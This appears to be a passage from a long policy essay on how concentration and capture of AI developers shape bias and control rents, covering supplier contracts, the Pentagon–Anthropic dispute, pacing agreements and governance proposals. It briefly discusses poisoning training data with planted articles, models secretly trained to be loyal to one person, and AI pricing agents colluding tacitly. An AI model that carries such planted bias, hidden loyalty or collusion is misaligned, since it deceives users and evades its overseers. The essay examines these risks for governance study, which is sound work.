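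So a minority stake that brings only a share of the profits makes a small difference. Control matters more, and an investor can have a good deal of it without owning many shares. Sharma cites a January 2025 staff report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, which found that these deals tie the most promising developers to the companies they might otherwise displace. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* describes a similar dependence on computing power, since developers need more and more of it and only a few companies can supply it.

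Long contracts tie AI developers more closely to their suppliers. According to Common Dreams' *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?*, an opinion piece that cites Anthropic's stock market filing, the company has $657 billion of infrastructure deals with companies including Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. It must pay $498 billion of that even if it never uses the computing capacity. A developer with bills of that size can't easily defy the companies it owes, at least two of which offer AI products of their own. A supplier could use this position to steer a model, but the contracts aren't evidence that any supplier has done so.

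Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face raises the same concern about distribution. According to UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*, Nvidia said when it announced the deal that more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies used the site and had shared at least 3 million models there. Open-weight models are users' best protection against a captor who holds all the commercial systems, and Hugging Face is where most people look for them. Whoever runs the site could favour some models in its search results without removing any. Developers could move their files elsewhere fairly cheaply, but they would have to persuade users to look there.

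Justice Department officials have asked whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI, according to *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. They have also asked whether Nvidia offered larger chip allocations to customers who also bought its networking equipment. If chips are scarce, a supplier that can do that could attach other conditions too. The department routinely asks such questions about mergers, and these inquiries may not lead to any action.

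Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, a chip start-up, and hired its engineers without buying the company. A deal like this can remove most of a rival's ability to compete while leaving the number of companies unchanged.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised to keep the site open to other chip makers, but he resigned in November. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports that developers worried that his successor might not share his enthusiasm for open models. The purchase should close in the first half of 2027, so regulators still have time to make the promise a binding condition.

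### What a bust would do

Shared ownership could increase quickly if investors stopped paying for developers' losses. Fat Tail Daily's *Off the Rails* (2026), an investment newsletter, reported in late November that chip shares had fallen roughly 40 percent from their June peak and that Anthropic's newly listed shares were trading below their issue price. Such falls often reverse, and the newsletter's guess was that the boom would continue.

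In the earlier example of a market with room for just five developers, a lasting fall in customers' spending by half would force two of them out. The remaining three would each earn about $2.8 billion before training costs. With a fourth, each would earn only $1.6 billion, less than the $2 billion that training costs.

The survivors of an AI bust would probably be companies with other sources of income. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, compares such a bust to the railway busts of the nineteenth century. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), he warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Regulators may find it hard to object after a bust, since American merger law makes some allowance for buying a company that would otherwise fail.

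If a larger company buys a failed developer's models, it gets the users, their stored memories and the right to rewrite the system's objective. If the developer publishes its models before closing, users gain an alternative that nobody can buy back. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that open-weight models could remain useful after an AI bust. The paper is pessimistic overall, arguing that the conditions that spread the benefits of earlier infrastructure booms are missing this time. A failing developer's creditors would also prefer selling its models to giving them away.

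### Different systems with the same faults

Systems with separate owners may still have the same biases, because developers train their models on much of the same public text and often try to please the same customers. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that competition would keep American AI from becoming a "digital monoculture". Competition should help, but models competing for the same people can also develop the same faults, as El and Zou's two models did.

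Shared faults matter because people often check one assistant's answer by asking another. Suppose five assistants each give the same wrong answer to a certain kind of question 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all five will be wrong together on about one such question in 3,000. If half of each assistant's errors instead come from a source they all learned from, all five will be wrong together on about one in ten, and adding more assistants will hardly change that.

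Dividing the planner into 250 systems protected users because a captor had to pay to get into each one, but that protection disappears if one campaign can reach all 250 through a source they share. For example, a captor could fill the web with articles favourable to an industry, since every developer collects web pages for training and most assistants search the web for answers. The campaign could cost ten times as much as getting into a single system and still be much cheaper than getting into all 250 separately.

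Such a captor has less control than someone who can rewrite a system's objective, because developers filter their data, other people publish opposing articles, and the captor can't fine-tune the result. The bias might reach only 2 on the scale in the running example. But at that level each user loses $2 a year, which is less than the cost of leaving, and the bias is worth $2 billion to the captor across 100 million users. Users who notice and switch anyway will find the same slant in the next system.

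Each developer can filter planted articles out of its own training data, but small developers may not be able to afford to do it well. Sharing one list of unreliable sites would be cheaper, but whoever kept the list would influence what all their models learned, and so would be worth capturing.

### Competitors who stop competing

Captors with separate systems might also agree, openly or not, to leave one another's users alone. In the earlier example of four captors who all set the bias at 10, one of them could go from $2.5 billion a year to $9 billion by easing its bias slightly. The others would respond, and suppose each then earned $1 billion a year, its share of the $4 billion prize. With δ again measuring how much a captor values the next period's income, sticking to the arrangement pays if

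2.5 ≥ 9(1 − δ) + 1 × δ

which requires δ to be at least 0.81. With two captors the threshold is 0.57, and with ten it is 0.93. Having more systems therefore makes collusion harder to sustain, which is a real advantage of plurality that has nothing to do with any one user's cost of leaving.

Captors can also sustain an arrangement more easily when they react faster to one of them breaking it. With four captors, one who values next year's income at 70 percent of this year's will break the arrangement if the other three need a year to respond. If they can respond within a month, the relevant δ is the value of next month's income relative to this month's, about 0.97, and the arrangement holds with four captors and even with ten. AI agents that watch competitors' products all day and adjust at once could shorten the reaction time to almost nothing.

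Companies may not need to communicate to get this result. If many landlords let the same software suggest their rents, it can keep rents high even if the landlords never talk to each other. New York passed a law against some uses of such software, including RealPage's. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Competition Currents* (2026), a federal court had blocked enforcement, and in October 2026 the state asked it to lift the block, arguing that the delay harmed consumers. RealPage and others say the law violates federal law and the constitution. Shops that let agents built on one AI model set their prices could run into the same problem, and customers would then learn little by comparing those shops.

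Collusion over prices is easier to maintain than collusion over bias. Anyone can look up a competitor's price, but a captor can't be sure how strongly a rival's assistant favours a sponsor without testing it at length. But lowering a bias that users don't notice attracts no new users, so each captor leaves it high without any agreement.

### A customer that can press every supplier

Governments buy AI as well as regulate it, and in 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic change its terms. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon then sought to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic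 insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. A few days earlier, Hegseth had proposed applying the Defense Production Act to Anthropic, which would have treated the company as essential to national security.

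The declaration ended the Pentagon's own use of Claude and also affected other companies. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that defence contractors and their subcontractors may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report it and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. A contractor with 1,000 staff, of whom 100 do defence work, might drop Claude altogether instead of paying for two systems. Anthropic would then lose ten times as many users as the rule required.

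Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the ban in March. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports her view that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command. In August she struck down the declaration made under one of the laws, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. MeriTalk notes that her ruling still let the Pentagon choose another supplier by lawful means.

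The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the declaration under the other law on September 25, by two to one. It held that this law, a 2018 act on federal purchasing, does not require the government to show that a supplier has bad intentions. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought it did. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by another law firm, Steptoe, summarises the evidence the court relied on. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

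The court also treated Anthropic's role as the model's developer as a risk in itself. The government had dropped its claim that the company could alter the government version of Claude after delivery, but according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. That is true of every company that makes an AI model, so the reasoning would let the Pentagon exclude almost any developer whose terms it disliked.

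A government that can exclude developers for refusing its demands doesn't have to capture each system separately. Once it has excluded one, the others know what may happen to them if they refuse. Threats that work are also cheap, so the small sums a government spends on influencing developers would be a poor guide to how much influence it has. Seventeen former national security officials, who had served under presidents of both parties, made a similar argument in asking the full court to rehear the case. They wrote that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to exclusion.

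In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) makes the serious counterargument that the military can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. In rent-seeking terms, a developer that can decide what an army's AI system will refuse to do holds part of the prize, and no voter chose the developer. Many people would rather leave that decision to an elected government. But the government also has a large say in what counts as lawful, and a supplier's restrictions are most useful when the law is slow to forbid something harmful.

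Purchasing rules can influence models more quietly. A July 2025 executive order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Any buyer may reasonably want both, but officials have to decide which answers are neutral. If developers find it cheaper to train one model for all their customers, the officials' judgment will also affect the answers everyone else gets. Separate government versions, such as the one Anthropic made, limit this effect.

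Competition among developers helped the Pentagon in this dispute, because OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department and gave it an alternative. If each developer has an 80 percent chance of refusing a certain demand, a government facing one developer has a 20 percent chance of getting what it wants. With five developers that decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is 67 percent. Having more developers therefore makes it easier for a government to find one that will meet a demand that harms outsiders.

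Members of the public who switched to Claude during the dispute changed only their own assistants. Neither they nor the people a surveillance system might watch had any say in which model the Pentagon would use. By mid-November, Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending and the administration was urging the full court to reject it, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. A win for Anthropic would protect contractors who want to keep using Claude and developers who want to keep their restrictions, but the Pentagon could still buy from a developer without such restrictions.

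## Ways to coordinate without creating a single prize

Developers in a race need a way to slow down together, but any body strong enough to slow all of them may become worth capturing. Several proposals fall between leaving rivals alone and merging them into one planner. Some slow the race but enlarge the prize, and others do the reverse.

### Merging the Western developers

Forethought tentatively opposes a single Western project, after considering how a merger would affect racing, security and the concentration of power. A merger would end the race between Western companies, but the benefit may be smaller than it looks because teams inside one project can race each other, and a government could restrain separate companies through regulation. Separate companies also have reasons to scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety research, if only to look more responsible.

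Pooling Western chips would probably lengthen the American lead over China, and a developer with a long lead can slow down at the most dangerous point without falling behind. But China might merge its own developers in response, and a government that had justified merging Western developers as the way to beat China would find it hard to explain a pause.

One project would have fewer systems to protect from theft and more money to protect them. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has an independent 10 percent chance each year of stealing a model from each of five developers. Its chance of stealing at least one is 41 percent, so a merged project would be safer unless its own annual risk exceeded 41 percent. It might, because a project with the West's only frontier models would attract earlier and more determined attacks. Forethought also thinks that the American government could secure several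 developers if it chose to.

Concentration of power was the deciding factor in the verdict. Without competitors, few outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to discover that someone had trained the project's models to be secretly loyal to that person. The project would also be closer to the government, since a president can give one project more attention than each of six. In the running example, leaving the merged system would again cost $50, and the prize would rise from $4 billion back to $10 billion.

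A government could forbid the project to lobby or invest in the media. But a later government could drop that ban, just as it could drop a policy of licensing the project's models to other companies.

Forethought is tentative about its conclusion. It puts the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many researchers do, and concedes that a higher risk could outweigh the concern about power. It is more confident that how well a project is designed matters more than how many projects there are.

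It also suggests ways to limit a leader without merging developers. A law could make the leading developer sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The law could also make it sell rivals the parameters of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used to train its best one. If shared models cut the leader's advantage in the earlier example from $45 a year per user to $10, leaving costs a user $15 and the prize falls from $10 billion to about $5.5 billion. Selling the parameters limits capture more than selling access, because a company that only buys access still gets the leader's defaults.

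### A project owned by several countries

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favours a merger if several democracies control it together. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Nine countries would found it: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Members would ban frontier training outside the project and contract one or more companies to do the work. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model parameters and have access to a switch that shuts down the data centres.

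The United States would have 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Countries that follow the rules would share 10 percent, and other members and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would get none. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

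Constraints on the AI's objective count as a major decision. One of them should prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. To remove that constraint, a captor would have to win over the United States and at least five other founders. If the captor had even odds of winning over each country, the chance of success would be at most 18 percent, compared with 50 percent if the United States alone were enough.

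The protection has two gaps. The draft does not list the parts of the objective that the constraints leave open as a major decision, so the United States could presumably settle them alone. The treaty text in the appendix also omits the rule about two thirds of the founders. Without it, if companies bought the whole 23 percent and their shares didn't count in the voting, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, and could change the constraints by itself.

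The project would end the race among its members and could ease the race with other countries, since those that stay out but follow the rules would still share the profits. Forethought has grown more hesitant about the plan since drafting it, partly because it now thinks ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to produce AI that does what people intend.

### One trainer and many sellers

Forethought also suggests letting a central project do only the first stage of training and the safety tests. The project would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. Only the project could make models much more powerful, so the companies would have no reason to race to do so, but users could still choose between sellers.

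How far this shrinks the prize depends on how much bias survives the sellers' changes. Suppose someone who captures the project can give every model a bias of 2, as the campaign that planted articles in training data did. Users can't escape this bias by switching sellers. Someone who captures a seller can then add a bias of about 2.5 before users find it worth $8 to switch to an honest seller. The total prize is about $4.5 billion, slightly more than with fully separate systems and much less than with one planner.

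Whoever captured the project might also threaten to stop supplying any seller that trained the bias out. If the threat worked, every seller's system would have the bias the captor chose, and the prize could return to $10 billion. The arrangement therefore needs a rule that the project supply all sellers on equal terms, and an outside body to enforce it.

### Agreeing to slow down

Rivals could also stay separate and agree to go slower. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed doing this in three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks a pause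 would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

American antitrust law may forbid the second step. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, and courts judge most of them by weighing benefits against harms. They condemn a few kinds without weighing anything, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains why a joint pause resembles one of these. In Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, he sets out three versions of a scheme in which developers stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

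- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause. This is probably legal, because there is no agreement, but one developer pausing alone mostly changes who is in the lead.
- Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend in court, though one firm's failed test still holds back another firm's products.
- The developers sign an agreement with one another. This is the riskiest, because the commitments, notices and penalties that would make a pause hold are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

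Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding to protect the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient when the risk is catastrophic, but a company would have to accept years of litigation and possibly triple damages to find out.

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, told Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to go ahead without waiting for anybody. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints his argument that their companies need no permission because they are a duopoly at the frontier, and that customers already prefer reliable models. But he also says the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence is for the two of them to agree not to. According to Felstead, such an agreement between the two leading firms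 could break the law.

Law360's summary of Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver. Amodei's essay makes a milder claim, that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

Antitrust officials were mostly unsympathetic. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. He is probably right about sharing information on security flaws, which a 2014 policy statement covers, but the statement doesn't settle whether companies may agree on how fast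 to develop AI or when to release it.

### How a slowdown can raise the rent

In the earlier example of a market with room for five developers, each earned $2 billion a year before training costs, which were also $2 billion. Suppose they agree to halve their spending on training. Each then keeps $1 billion a year that it used to spend on getting ahead of the others.

The extra profit will attract newcomers if they are free to enter. With seven developers, each earns $1.02 billion before training costs, just enough to cover those costs, and an eighth developer would lose money.

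| | Training cost of each | Developers | Commercial rent of each | Average margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agreement | $2 billion | 5 | $0 | 10% |
| Slowdown, newcomers free to enter | $1 billion | 7 | $0.02 billion | 7.1% |
| Slowdown, newcomers shut out | $1 billion | 5 | $1 billion | 10% |

With free entry, the slowdown gives users more developers to choose from and lowers developers' margins, though users wait longer for better models. If newcomers can't enter, the same slowdown gives the five developers a combined $5 billion a year. The agreement works as a cartel only if something keeps newcomers out, and critics of pacing think regulation would keep them out.

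Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece, points out that a large company can absorb the fixed cost of audits more easily than a start-up. It cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years without approving a new major carrier. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes Amodei's plan as raising rivals' costs, because a limit that Anthropic accepts voluntarily becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on everyone. It says Amodei plays both parts in what the economist Bruce Yandle called "Bootleggers and Baptists". Both groups favoured bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers for the extra customers.

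Critics on the left make a similar complaint. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic was already winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. The summary of Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

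A selfish motive doesn't make the danger imaginary, though, so it is more useful to ask which developers a limit would bind. If it bound only the leaders, their followers would catch up. Suppose the quality advantage of a user's system over the next best one then fell from $3 a year to $1. Leaving would cost $6, and the prize would fall from $4 billion to about $3.5 billion. If the rules instead drove the followers out and the advantage grew to $13, leaving would cost $18, and the prize would rise to $6 billion. Exempting the followers also carries a risk, since a less careful developer could take the lead while the others wait.

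The evaluators' independence also matters, because they would know more about each developer's plans than any competitor does. Sacks says METR, the evaluation group Amodei suggests, has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator that earns $200 million a year from a company has a reason not to upset it. A levy on all developers, paid into a fund that chooses the evaluators, would weaken that reason.

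### Making the slowdown a law

A statute would solve most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a binding law aren't conspiring, as Felstead notes. The developers also wouldn't have to discuss their plans with one another. By November, Amodei was emphasising this route. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier.

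*Anthropic* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, describes the speed limit, under which a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to make its future models more capable. Regulators could extend the wait. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait on its own, and that it had delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks. If each model takes four months to build with the help of the last, a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to about seven months. No developer would lose its place as long as the rule bound all of them.

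Whoever enforces such a law would also be worth influencing. The leading developers disagree about who that should be. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wants a federal agency, like the aviation regulator, with the power to block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a standards body that the industry pays for and the government oversees, like the one that regulates stockbrokers. Altman suggests an American-led international forum that certifies countries and companies.

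An industry-funded body would be the easiest for incumbents to influence. An agency that can block any release has more power to abuse, because it can trade its approval for changes to a model's answers. A narrow legal test, such as whether a developer has waited 90 days, is therefore safer and much easier for outsiders to check than a broad power to decide whether a model is good for the public.

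The American government already has some of this power without any such test. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. They want Congress to create an expert agency that would both require safety tests and encourage competition. An agency with both duties would at least have to consider newcomers when it writes its safety rules.

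Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, may push through a bill, although the White House may resist. China may not cooperate either. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called pacing an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "regulatory monopolies".

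### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on voluntary controls and audits and leaves most of these decisions to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or specify how to test.

The accord therefore creates almost no new prize, because nobody gains power over all six companies. But a company that can choose its own auditor can choose a lenient one. A common auditor could hold every company to one standard and spread the cost of good tests over all the systems, but anyone attempting capture would then need to influence only that auditor. Several approved auditors, assigned to companies by lot, would avoid both problems.

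The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter essay, warns that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences whether a competitor's model passes it. The companies have little official guidance on what they may discuss. The Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and the antitrust agencies asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026.

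### An objective that nobody gains by seizing

A different approach is to build a single powerful system but try to give it an objective that would be the same whoever built it. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed such an objective in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and it would act only where those wishes agree.

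One of Yudkowsky's aims was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's starting point. If every team would build the same AI, no team would gain much by building it first. In the Armstrong race model, this would reduce enmity to zero, and every team would then take full precautions. A shared objective would remove both the prize and the race, which none of the other proposals does.

The public choice reply is that somebody still has to write and interpret the objective. The drafters must decide whose wishes count, including whether those of children, future generations or animals do, and how far the AI should go in imagining wiser versions of people. They must also decide how much agreement is enough. If the wiser versions of 70 percent of people would favour some policy, the AI can act under a 60 percent threshold but not under an 80 percent one, so a group that cares about the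 policy has a reason to spend money on influencing the threshold.

Bias would also be very hard to detect, because nobody can check what they would have wanted if they had known more, the way a shopper can check whether a recommended kettle is overpriced. Anyone who secretly replaced the objective would still gain the whole $10 billion, and users would have no other system to move to. Yudkowsky himself later treated the idea as a goal for when people can reliably give AI very complicated objectives, not for the first powerful systems.

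The reply shows that the prize would not be zero, but it could still be small. If the drafters settle 80 percent of what a captor could have steered, and the value falls in proportion, the prize drops from $10 billion to $2 billion, half of the $4 billion prize with competing systems. The two prizes are equal when 40 percent is left to interpretation. Courts interpret constitutions in much the same way. People fight over who becomes a judge, but they would probably fight harder over control of a government with no constitution.

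### Sharing the winnings

The windfall clause, mentioned earlier as a way to calm a race, divides the money without changing the objective. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, limits it to profits that amount to a substantial share of the world's output. A company can promise this cheaply because it will probably never earn that much.

The clause would not cover most of the prize in the running example. $10 billion is less than 0.01% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year. Much of the control rent also never appears as the developer's profit, because it goes to sponsors, officials or an owner with political aims.

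If the clause did apply, it would create a new fund to fight over. Suppose a company has to give away half of any profit above 1 percent of world output, and it earns $3 trillion a year. It would owe $900 billion a year, and a committee that could choose the recipients would control 90 times as much money as the planner's captor does. Paying everyone in the world an equal share, about $110 a year, would leave much less to lobby for. Lobbyists would then focus on changing the formula, so the company should commit to the formula before anyone knows who will win.

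### Coordination by many centres

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, studied how people manage common resources without either a central authority or private ownership. One of her cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990) is Törbel, a Swiss village whose farmers share mountain pastures. Each farmer gains from sending another cow up the mountain, but all of them suffer if the cows eat the pasture bare, much as AI developers each gain from moving fast but share the danger. Since 1517, the village has not let anyone send up more cows than they can feed over the winter. A local official fines those who break the rule and keeps half of each fine.

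Ostrom found that arrangements like this last when they have clear membership, monitors who answer to the members, penalties that start small and rise, and cheap ways to settle disputes. Outside authorities must also respect the members' right to make their own rules, and large systems need several layers. She and her husband Vincent called such systems polycentric, meaning that they have many formally independent centres of decision. Vincent Ostrom developed the idea in 1961 with Robert Warren and Charles Tiebout, who had already argued that people can choose between towns.

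Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. The leading developers are few and know one another, and embedded evaluators could do the work of Törbel's official. Antitrust law is an obstacle to another condition, that members have the right to make their own rules. But Törbel also illustrates why that law exists, because the association that protected the pasture also kept newcomers out. A village rule of 1483 denied outsiders who bought land there any right to the common pastures.

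The comparison is weaker on two other points. A village that overgrazes for a summer can send fewer cows to the pasture the next year, but the developers may not get another chance after a catastrophe. Törbel's farmers also suffered from their own overgrazing, while most of the people a dangerous AI system would harm have no part in making the developers' rules. Polycentric governance of AI would need to include governments and the public as decision-makers, as well as the companies.

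Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, make a broader case for markets governed by democracies, even in a distant future with very advanced AI. They argue that a central AI planner would lack information that exists only when people choose between products at various prices. If a market has no failures, even a perfect planner could not make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. When dominant firms emerge, governments can break them up, as the United States did with Standard Oil. Goldstein and Salib also value democracy for correcting errors, since voters need only notice that things are going badly and vote the government out.

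The last point applies well to AI objectives. A society with several systems can compare their results and abandon a bad one, but a society with a single planner has no other system to compare it with. Goldstein and Salib also expect AI to make bargains easier to negotiate and enforce. That could help developers keep a promise to go slowly, though it would equally help them keep a promise not to compete.

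Their argument is least convincing about harms that affect people outside a transaction. They hold that such harms are nearly always local, like car crashes, and that governments can handle them with taxes and lawsuits. But in the race models, one developer's unsafe system ruins everybody, including its rivals' customers. Lawsuits can't adequately deter that, because no company could pay for the damage and there might be no court left to order payment. A plural society therefore needs limits that apply before developers release a system and that bind every developer able to cause this kind of harm.
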